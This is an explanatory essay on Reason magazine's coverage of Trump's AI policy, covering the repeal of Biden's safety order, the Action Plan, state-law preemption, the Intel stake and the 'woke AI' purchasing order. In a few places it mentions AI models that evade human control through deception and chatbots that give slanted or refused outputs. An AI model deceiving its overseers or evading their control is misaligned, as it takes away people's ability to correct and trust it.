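# Reason magazine on Trump's AI policy: the repeal of Biden's order, the AI Action Plan and the "woke AI" order

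## Reason and the repeal of Biden's AI order

Reason is an American libertarian magazine published in print and at reason.com by the Reason Foundation, a nonprofit. The foundation also employs policy analysts, whose commentary appears separately at reason.org. The magazine's site hosts the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. The magazine, the foundation's analysts and the blog do not speak for one another. The magazine and the foundation both hold the libertarian view that government should neither direct an industry nor police speech, which bears on much of President Donald Trump's policy on artificial intelligence (AI).

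On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety. He signed a replacement on January 23. In July the Senate rejected a proposal to bar states for ten years from enforcing AI laws, and on July 23 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a 28-page list of more than 90 recommended federal actions. The same day, Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing.

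### What Executive Order 14110 required

Most of Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets tasks and deadlines for federal agencies. The part that affected AI companies was section 4.2, in which Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from any company developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covers large general-purpose models that do well at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, or evading human control through deception.

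These companies had to describe their training runs and the security around them. They also had to disclose who held the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report those too. The reporting requirement did not let officials delay or forbid a release. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president emergency powers over industry, for legal authority.

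The safety section also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology 270 days to help write guidelines for safe development and red-teaming. The Energy Department had to build tools for checking whether a model's outputs could pose nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Homeland Security had to add AI guidance to the safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and other officials were then to take steps to make at least parts of those guidelines mandatory. Critics who expected guidance to become regulation could cite that last instruction.

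Section 7 dealt with civil rights. Biden wanted guidance from the Labor Department for federal contractors that use AI in hiring, guidance from the housing department on tenant-screening software, and a plan from the health department for the use of algorithms in public benefits.

The Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House’s pro-innovation artificial intelligence ‘action plan’*, a commentary from later in 2025, describes Biden's order differently, as one that "focused on public support for regulations that reduced bias in AI products". That misstates the order's emphasis. The order does address bias. Its opening paragraph lists discrimination among AI's harms, and its definition of red-teaming mentions discriminatory outputs. But equity is the fourth of its eight principles and safety is the first. Section 7, on equity, mostly tells officials to coordinate, report and write guidance,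 while the reports the order required from developers concerned weapons, hacking and loss of control. The foundation's description leaves out this national-security reporting duty, which ended when the order was repealed.

The description resembles the 2024 Republican platform, in which the party accused Biden's order of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas". The R Street Institute's *Trump’s New AI Executive Order Begins Undoing Biden’s Bureaucratic Mess* quotes that line.

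### What the repeal undid

Trump revoked the order along with many other Biden directives. Lawyers immediately saw unresolved questions. The law-firm alert *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) addressed projects already under way, and another firm, Mintz (2025), described uncertainty about guidance that agencies had issued or were still preparing. Revoking an order withdraws its instructions but does not automatically withdraw published agency guidance or change statutes. The Fair Housing Act, for example, covered tenant-screening software before Biden requested guidance on the subject and continued to cover it after Trump revoked the order.

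In the replacement order of January 23, printed in the Federal Register (2025), Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever might obstruct American "AI dominance". Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. Trump named only two documents, both budget-office memoranda on agencies' own use and purchase of AI, and gave the budget office 60 days to revise them. He gave his advisers 180 days to write what became the AI Action Plan.

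Some of Biden's policy survived. Frazier (2025) noted in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* that Trump left in place a separate Biden order of January 2025 on data centers and the energy to run them, perhaps because he wanted the AI sector to grow. The Conference Board pointed out that Biden's officials had set up the US AI Safety Institute, the government body meant to check leading models for excessive risk, on the same day as the revoked order but on a separate legal footing. The revocation therefore did not abolish the institute, but it left its future unclear.

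In the January 23 order, Trump also declared that America must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", a demand that has little to do with deregulation. Libertarians who welcomed the repeal had some reason to worry about who would judge whether a system met that standard, and the "woke AI" order followed six months later.

### Reason's verdict

Reason's *Biden Issues 'A.I. Red Tape Wishlist'*, published the day after Biden signed the order, describes it as central planning for AI and objects to its use of emergency powers. A newsletter from Reason (2023) quoted the magazine's Ronald Bailey as arguing that foreign developers, who are not bound by American rules, could overtake domestic ones held up by bureaucracy.

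The magazine came back to the order in its March 2025 issue. There Jack Nicastro (2025), in *Will Trump Embrace the AI Future or Succumb to His Protectionist Impulses?*, still treated the repeal as something to come. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, saw the reporting duty as typical of an administration that dwelt on AI's risks at the expense of its benefits. Marc Scribner, a senior policy analyst at the Reason Foundation, predicted that Trump would revoke the order and drop Biden's precautionary approach. (Scribner's word "precautionary", if it is Scribner's and not Nicastro's paraphrase, fits the text far better than the foundation's later talk of bias.)

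Nicastro cited Trump's first term as evidence that he would regulate lightly. A 2019 executive order aimed at American leadership in AI, and in a November 2020 memorandum the budget office warned agencies against holding AI "to an impossibly high standard". Chilson also celebrated the choice of David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as White House AI and cryptocurrency czar.

Nicastro spent much of the article on problems that a repeal could not fix. Trump's first administration had sued Facebook and Google under antitrust law, and his new nominees, Gail Slater at the Justice Department and Mark Meador at the Federal Trade Commission, suggested that such suits would continue. Trump had also begun export controls, which Biden expanded, and other countries responded with tariffs. By Nicastro's account, those tariffs made the chips that AI needs more expensive to produce in the United States, though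 he gave no figures for the increase.

State law was the remaining worry. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, counted hundreds of state AI bills. Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House task force on AI, doubted that Congress would pass a law to override state AI laws.

This article is the only source for Reason's view of the repeal, and it is a forecast with a question for a title. In it, the magazine expected to like the repeal but not the rest of Trump's AI policy. Free-market opinion from after the repeal comes instead from allies such as the R Street Institute, which praised Trump for having "rightly hit the reset button".

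### Was the reporting duty worth keeping?

Libertarians raise two kinds of objection to the duty, which differ a lot in strength. The first is legal. Chilson (2024) complained in House testimony that Biden had imposed new burdens on AI and software without authorization from Congress. Huddleston (2024), also testifying to the House, called the use of the Defense Production Act the order's most notable overreach. She warned that power claimed by a president is hard to take back, and that nobody should assume only friendly presidents will use it. What the next president did with AI makes that warning difficult to dismiss. Some people who liked the order also objected to its use of the act. *Reactions to the Executive Order*, a 2023 round-up that disagrees with many of the order's critics, concedes that it was "terrible" to keep invoking the act.

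The other objection, from Bailey, is that the order would slow American developers down. This would be a serious objection to a licensing scheme, but it is much weaker against a reporting requirement, since a company could still train and release its model on whatever schedule it liked. The threshold also spared small firms, as few organizations can afford 10²⁶ operations. Bailey's argument is stronger against the plan to make infrastructure guidelines mandatory.

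Defenders of the reporting duty argue that a developer learns months before anyone else that its model can help design a pathogen or break into a power company's network. Officials who defend against such attacks need that time, and if reporting is optional, the company with the most alarming results has the most reason to hide them. The duty's defenders therefore would not accept a voluntary version as a fair substitute. Their argument doesn't answer Huddleston, but it does suggest that the proper remedy was a statute from Congress, and the repeal put nothing in the duty's place.

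### Federal review returns

By May 2026 Trump was quietly reviving government review of powerful models before release, an idea his own officials had mocked, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but postponed it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, relays reports that Sacks, who was no longer in the job, and other industry leaders had called the president, which would support Chilson's confidence in Sacks.

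Trump signed a narrower order on June 2. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. Lawfare observed that the drafters included this provision because they expected the order to be criticized as back-door licensing.

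Journalists disagreed about the new order, as shown by the headlines of Bloomberg Government's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) and Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). Both readings are defensible, because the order is mild compared with the draft that Trump shelved but reverses his position of January 2025. It also goes further than Biden's order in one respect. Biden required reports about a model, whereas Trump wants access to the model itself, though he does not compel it.

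Reason's main concern was compulsion. Elizabeth Nolan Brown reviewed the order the next day in Reason's *Do You Trust the Government to Control AI?* and found it "admirably restrained", at least for that week. She emphasized section 3(c). Most of the article, though, is about Senator Bernie Sanders, who had just proposed a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, that would give the federal government half of the largest AI companies and a say in running them. Against Sanders, Brown makes the basic libertarian argument that private companies may build things the public dislikes, but only a government can forbid everyone from experimenting or force every developer to open its models to surveillance and military use.

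Almost any policy would look restrained next to that proposal, so the comparison favors Trump. The people Brown quotes raise harder questions. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, approved of the voluntary design but noted that the order sets no clear criteria for which models it covers and gives officials a say over who gets early access, a power they could use against a company that had fallen out with the administration. Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute worried about a "growing fusion" of government priorities and private innovation.

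Events since then have supported the worriers. In July the Cato Institute (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude Fable was back in public use after export controls, which Cato called questionable, had kept it offline for weeks. In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, so a progressive think tank now makes much the same complaint as Londoño and Crews. The charge of licensing in practice has not been proven, and an unpublished framework is hard to judge from outside. But the disclaimer on which Brown's praise depended is also less reassuring when outsiders can't read the rules.

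The September 29 accord relies even more on the companies' promises. Executives from SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia came to the White House for it, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as instructions to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

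## The AI Action Plan: deregulation praised, subsidies criticized

In January 2025, Trump told advisers to plan his AI policy, and they finished in July. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It only makes recommendations, and does not itself repeal rules or appropriate money. Its effects depend on what agencies, and in some cases Congress, do afterwards.

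The first pillar begins with deregulation. The White House science office would ask businesses and the public which federal rules hold AI back, and the budget office would work with every agency to revise or repeal them. Officials would also review Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden. But much of the pillar expands the government's role. The White House wants support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, as well as a national research strategy, automated laboratories and retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI. It also wants every federal employee whose work could benefit from language models to have access to them. The Reason Foundation saw possible savings in this, citing what it called preliminary evidence from a Pennsylvania pilot in which 175 state employees reported saving an average of 95 minutes a day with ChatGPT.

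Under the second pillar, the government would give data centers faster environmental permits and access to federal land, expand the power grid, bring back chip manufacturing and train electricians. Under the third, the United States would sell allies complete packages of American AI hardware and software, tighten export controls on chips and test the most powerful models for national-security risks.

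### Reason's case against the spending

In *Here's How the AI Action Plan Will Accelerate—and Throttle—AI Innovation*, published the same week, Reason welcomed the review of federal rules and the plan's financial pressure on states that regulate AI heavily. It objected to what it called "heavy-handed industrial policy", the use of government money to steer an industry, and cited the research strategy, spending under the CHIPS and Science Act (the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking) and funds for job training. The National Taxpayers Union's *The New U.S. AI Action Plan’s Missed Opportunity* likewise found that the plan leans toward "industrial strategy".

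Reason argues that AI does not need taxpayers' dollars because private investment has driven the industry's growth. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence put private investment in American AI at $109 billion in 2024, nearly 12 times China's $9.3 billion. Reason also argues that subsidies do harm because they "crowd out private funding, encourage bad investment, and discourage productivity".

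The three measures the article criticizes are smaller than it suggests. The research strategy is a document meant to guide federal research spending, not a new fund. The White House asks agencies to make AI skills a priority within existing training programs. The article omits that the White House also wants the Treasury to clarify that employers can often pay for AI training tax-free, which would draw in private money. The CHIPS Act's research programs are one entry in a long list of authorities that agencies could use to invest in manufacturing. The same list includes Title III of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president finance private production. That would have been a better target for Reason, since libertarians had accused Biden of abusing the same act to collect safety reports.

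The magazine also named the plan's third pillar without discussing it, though in March Nicastro had counted export controls among the policies that hurt American AI. In that pillar, released in July, the White House proposed new controls on the components of chipmaking machines and "secondary tariffs" to press allies to comply.

What about crowding out? A grant can pay for something a company would have built anyway, or a public program can bid scarce engineers away from private employers. The $109 billion figure doesn't show either of these happening. It shows that investors are eager, which is a decent argument that commercial AI companies don't need subsidies. To show that subsidies drive private money away, Reason would need a case in which public money arrived and private money left. Investors put in their $109 billion when the CHIPS Act was already law. (That doesn't refute Reason,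 since the act pays for chips and investment might have been higher without it.)

The argument is weakest against basic research. A company that pays for a basic discovery can't keep most of the benefit, because its rivals read the results and hire the people who produced them. Companies therefore spend too little on such work, however rich they are, and a large total of private investment doesn't show that anyone is funding it. Access to computing power is a related problem. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, Vivek Chilukuri defends the National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot that gives academics access to computing. He fears that a few large companies will become gatekeepers without it. The White House backs the pilot but also proposes a remedy that libertarians should like, spot and forward markets where a startup could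 buy computing power without a long contract.

Reason's article includes an example of research that markets may neglect. The White House wants the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency to lead a program on interpretability (finding out why a model produces a given output), AI control systems and resistance to attack. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, told the magazine he was pleased to see it. In the next paragraph, Reason attacks the national research strategy, under which the White House intends to prioritize interpretability. The magazine therefore reports praise for the research and then rejects the public money that would pay for it, without making an exception or mentioning the conflict.

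Steinhauser also complained, with good reason, that the plan ignores artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or far exceeds people at most mental work. Neither term appears in the plan, though it addresses some of the concern under other names. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, praised the section on testing frontier models, in which the White House accepts that such systems may soon pose new national-security risks. But the risks it lists are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and security vulnerabilities. It leaves out models that evade human control, which Biden's order had covered, and it justifies interpretability research mainly by the need for predictable AI in defense.

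### Intel becomes a government holding

Reason's main example against subsidies is the chipmaker Intel. The CHIPS Act appropriated $53 billion, and in March 2024 the Biden administration promised Intel $19 billion. Scott Lincicome, the Cato Institute's vice president for general economics, says Intel had been foundering for years by then. Its stock fell so far in 2024 that, by Reason's account, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC considered buying the company in February 2025.

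In Intel's case, the government backed a weak company, which is a different problem from crowding out private investors. The example also can't show that the subsidy made Intel worse, because most of the money hadn't arrived. Intel had received $2.2 billion in CHIPS grants when the Trump administration struck its own deal with the company in August 2025, according to Quartz (2026).

In that deal the government took 433.3 million Intel shares, a 9.9 percent stake, at $20.47 each. It paid with $5.7 billion in CHIPS grants that Intel had been awarded but had not received and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, another federal program. Fortune (2025) reported that Trump's officials had regarded the CHIPS Act as a giveaway and now hoped to profit from it. A month earlier, in the Action Plan, the White House had promised taxpayers "a strong return on investment" from the same law, which few readers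 can have taken to mean that the government would acquire shares.

*‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) relays WIRED's account of how the government got its Intel shares, based on court documents from a shareholder's lawsuit. Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over ties to China. Later that month David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes record that the terms were not attractive as they stood. Two days later the directors approved the deal. The shareholder, Richard Paisner, alleges that they gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants.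 A judge is due to hear the case on December 10, 2026.

The government's stake in Intel has done well as an investment, though its value has been erratic. It was worth about $36 billion in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026). Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, puts it at about $61 billion on June 22 and $24 billion on November 6, still 2.75 times the purchase price. Nvidia also bought $5 billion of Intel shares in a deal that closed in December 2025.

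Reason's description of Intel as a "failing company" has not held up well, and Nvidia's purchase counts against the claim that public money drives out private money. But Intel's share price does not vindicate subsidies. The chip designers Arm and Marvell also hit records in June and then lost more than half their value, so much of Intel's rise and fall probably reflects investors' changing views of AI chips. Shapiro had also told Intel to consider the value, including with customers, of having the administration on its side. If customers choose Intel's chips because the president owns the stock, that is the kind of distortion libertarians warn about.

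The episode is a stronger argument against subsidies than the one Reason made in July. If one administration promises a grant but doesn't pay it, the next can use the money as leverage. Intel's directors had to weigh the terms against $8.9 billion the company had already been awarded.

### Did the plan revive the state-law moratorium?

In its closing sentence, Reason names only one thing that will "kick AI innovation into high gear", the plan's "revival" of the moratorium on state AI laws. White House policy is that AI-related federal funds should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", but also that Washington should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". The plan recommends a narrower action, in which the budget office works within existing law with agencies that run discretionary AI-related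 programs, so that they consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where state rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award".

Reason overstates this by describing it as directing agencies to withhold the money, and it omits the half of the sentence that protects prudent laws. But the comparison with the moratorium is better than it first looks, because by the end the Senate version had also become a condition on money. *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposed the idea, says it would have used $500 million in new broadband funding to make states accept the moratorium. Cantwell argued that the condition could reach all $42.45 billion of the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, while Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, claimed a narrower reach.

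Even so, a moratorium is a fixed rule that Congress writes, while the plan's clause is an instruction to use judgment. American Action Forum pointed out that the White House did not directly call for preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. It noted that Congress often attaches conditions to money, though its power to do so has limits. Agencies have less freedom, since they can add only the conditions that a statute allows. Chilukuri of CNAS thought the administration wanted "a similar effect" to the moratorium's and that the deterrent would depend on how broadly officials read "AI-related". Because the clause revived the moratorium's aim but not its fixed rule, "echoes", the word Reason uses earlier in the same article, is more accurate than "revival".

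Others on the right shared the magazine's enthusiasm. The Washington Examiner's *Two cheers for Trump’s AI action plan* called the clause a home run. Reason Foundation analysts approved of the plan's general direction but warned that the clause hands agencies a tool "to reward or penalize states on AI regulation at their own judgment". They cited a $100 million National Science Foundation grant to universities for AI research. Such funding could be at risk in any state whose laws an official considers burdensome.

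The example is a good one, because the university would lose the money over a law it didn't write. The agency would only have to find that the state's rules "may hinder" the grant's effectiveness. It is hard to see how a law on hiring software would hinder a mathematics project, but the standard is easy to meet and the agency itself decides whether a state's rules meet it. The foundation called this "a more politically directed tool" than the moratorium, which would have restricted Republican and Democratic states alike. On libertarian grounds, the foundation's argument is better than that of Reason, which liked the clause's purpose but did not ask who would apply it. Someone who distrusts official discretion should prefer a general rule, even a sweeping one, to case-by-case judgments by political appointees.

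### The December order and what came of it

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which expanded the July clause into a broader effort against state AI laws. It had the Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge those laws in court, and the Commerce Department was to list "onerous" ones by March 11, 2026. The order's main criteria, as quoted by Telecompetitor, covered laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" or force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. States on the list would lose access to BEAD money left over after broadband construction. This was much closer to the moratorium than anything in the July plan, because Trump was acting without the Senate to tie AI law to the same broadband program it had considered.

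Critics immediately objected that a president can't override state law by order, as in Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025). Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). They are right about the law. The Constitution, treaties, federal statutes and agency rules made under those statutes can displace state law, while an executive order instructs federal officials. But the objection applies more to the headlines about the order than to its main provisions, in which Trump tells officials to sue, make lists and withhold money. Whether they may withhold this money is a separate question, and the Senate's refusal to attach such a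 condition does not help the administration's case.

Officials have been slow to carry out the order. The Commerce Department missed its March deadline and still had not published its list when the law firm Jenner & Block wrote *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), after the government intervened in April. Guidance on the leftover broadband money, about $21 billion, was due the same day in March. The agency in charge postponed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026), and Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD ‘Non Deployment Funds’* (2026) reports that it had still not appeared in late June.

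The one court fight has been over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the only state AI law Trump named in the order, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The act required developers and users of AI in areas such as lending and hiring to disclose information and guard against discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) joined on April 24, arguing that such laws force models to "produce false results or promote ideological bias". The law firm Proskauer (2026) believed this was the first time since the order that the federal government had tried to strike down a state AI law.

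On May 14, before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mostly on notifying the people affected. The pressure may have worked, although Colorado legislators were already trying to amend and delay the original act. The case also gives the Reason Foundation's warning some support, because the administration picked a law from a Democratic state and attacked it in ideological terms. But that law was wide-ranging, and a neutral opponent of state regulation might have picked it too.

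*Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in June, found that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the year before. In Illinois, lawmakers almost unanimously passed a bill that would make developers of the largest models hire independent auditors. The report also found no sign that the White House had withheld money or gone to court under the order. The finding about court action is hard to reconcile with the Colorado case, unless that case is counted as xAI's lawsuit; the Justice Department's announcement did not mention the task force. Either way, fewer state bills can't have caused the surge of innovation that Reason expected from pressure on the states.

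The administration has meanwhile sought a stronger legal basis for preempting state laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast observed on November 29 that none of these moves is a statute.

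A bipartisan House draft would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), but members of both parties criticized it heavily. The leading bill is now the FRONTIER Act, from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, who had doubted in Reason that Congress would override the states. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate companies that use AI.

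Democrats take over the House in January 2027, and Trahan is asking for "floor preemption", under which federal rules would displace weaker state AI laws but leave stronger ones in force. The moratorium's supporters wanted nearly the reverse.

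## The order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing

A president has little power over state law but a good deal over what federal agencies buy. On July 23, 2025, the day the Action Plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which sets conditions for any large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, that the government buys.

### What the order requires

Trump's order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, opens with three examples of biased output. One major model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures users asked for. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, but made them for people of other races. A third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Trump blames diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). His definition of DEI covers distorting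 facts about race or sex, but also the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which a model can hardly avoid if someone asks about them.

Two of the three examples concern pictures, which the order does not directly cover. The order defines a large language model as one that gives natural-language responses, and Trump let agencies decide whether to apply the rules to other kinds of AI.

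Agencies may buy only models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires that a model not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

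That last exception makes the order milder than its title. Trump told the budget office to let vendors disclose such judgments by sharing a model's system prompt (the instructions it receives before any user input), specifications or test results. The office was also to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. The ban covers only what developers encode intentionally, so a slant absorbed from training data does not violate it. But the requirement that models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" has no exception for disclosure and is not limited to intentional bias, so a hostile official could rely on it instead.

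Every new contract for a language model must require compliance with both principles. If a vendor violates the contract and does not fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for decommissioning the model. Agencies should add the same terms to existing contracts where they can. Trump allowed exceptions for national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence, weapons and military command but not routine administration such as payroll.

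### The budget office's guidance

Trump gave the budget office 120 days to explain how agencies should apply the order. Its director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance three weeks late, on December 11, 2025, the same day Trump signed his order against state AI laws. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI". According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*, the guidance resembles the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts, and "woke" appears only in the title of the order.

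Agencies must ask anyone selling a language model for its acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card (which typically covers training, known risks and test scores), instructions for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. An agency that wants more, perhaps because the public will use the model, can ask about system prompts, content filters and training done abroad, and for the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. Agencies should make the relevant requirements "material" to payment, so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

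Vought exempted national security systems from the guidance but encouraged agencies to apply it to them anyway. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

Two weeks after that deadline, Hickok (2026) complained in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the guidance left vendors to evaluate themselves. It does not set a minimum level of detail for model cards or require independent tests. Hickok also objected that users' complaints would usually reach only the vendor. That is not quite fair, since Vought also told agencies to set up reporting processes for their own staff.

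The objection about existing contracts is harder to answer. Agencies must revise these only "to the extent practicable", or at the latest before they exercise an option to extend them, and most leading developers already had contracts. Musk's xAI had signed an 18-month deal in September 2025 to supply its chatbot Grok for $0.42 per agency. A coalition that included Hickok's organization told the budget office that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its repetition of Holocaust-denial talking points. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, had told senators that selling the government an untruthful model would have "pretty harsh" repercussions, but agencies kept using Grok and Hickok found no sign of any repercussions. That is evidence of lax enforcement, but not of enforcement against one political side, because officials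 had apparently not enforced the principles against anyone.

### The contract language softens

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for other agencies to use, had to turn the principles into contract language. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft, came out in March and was stricter than the order in several ways. It applied to AI systems in general and named DEI. It also barred contractors from encoding ideological judgments and omitted the order's exception for judgments that users can see, though contractors only had to make "commercial efforts" to comply. Officials could test a system at any time, using benchmarks they did not have to disclose.

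After industry objected, GSA published a revised clause in June. The law-firm alert *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell, 2026) lists the changes. GSA dropped the reference to DEI and narrowed the clause to language models that process government data. Contractors would now receive written notice of a violation, an explanation and a chance to fix it before they owed anything. Contractors still objected, and *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency received more than 75 comments. A coalition of contractors pointed out that a company reselling someone else's model cannot "guarantee model neutrality", and Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

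In the version it issued that autumn, GSA removed the ban on embedding partisan judgments and nearly all mention of "unbiased AI principles", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective when users ask for facts. GSA also capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning at 25 percent of the affected order. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and GSA planned to add it to its main catalog of contracts on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A formal rulemaking is still to come.

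So GSA's clause keeps the truth-seeking principle but drops most of the neutrality principle. That does not seem to satisfy the order, which says contracts must require compliance with both. But officials can still police ideology. They may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government", and may suspend its use at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) found that some earlier commenters were relieved by the new clause but still worried about how it would work in practice.

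### What Reason made of it

The White House's Action Plan also makes two recommendations against biased AI. The first is for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, though R Street pointed out that "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in it. The second is to change the purchasing rules so that agencies contract only with developers that keep their systems "free from top-down ideological bias", as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*. Read literally, that would make a company's eligibility depend on everything it makes, whereas the order applies to the model an agency buys.

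This difference explains why Chilson, of the Abundance Institute, was relieved by the order. He told Reason that the principles apply only to models the government procures, which "solves most of the concerns everyone was worried about". The magazine reported this without challenging it. Its Action Plan article called the demand for unbiased AI the plan's "most controversial and widely covered" part, but treated deregulation as more important. It also repeated the recommendation about the risk framework without mentioning that two of the three terms do not appear in the framework. The article does not criticize the order directly, though it says the effect on the Pentagon's existing AI contracts was unclear.

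Two days before Trump signed the order, the magazine had itself complained about biased models in government. Reason's *Pentagon Awards up to $200 Million to AI Companies* covered contracts worth up to that much each for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Its main objection to Anthropic concerned the "constitution", a published list of principles used to train its model Claude. Some of these came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes rights to housing and paid holidays. Another principle told Claude to prefer answers less likely to offend people from less industrialized or capitalistic countries. Reason thought that military AI should instead "reflect and prioritize the values of the nation they are serving". (The article also claims that Claude relies on its constitution instead of reinforcement learning. In fact Anthropic's method uses both, with an AI model judging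 answers against the constitution.)

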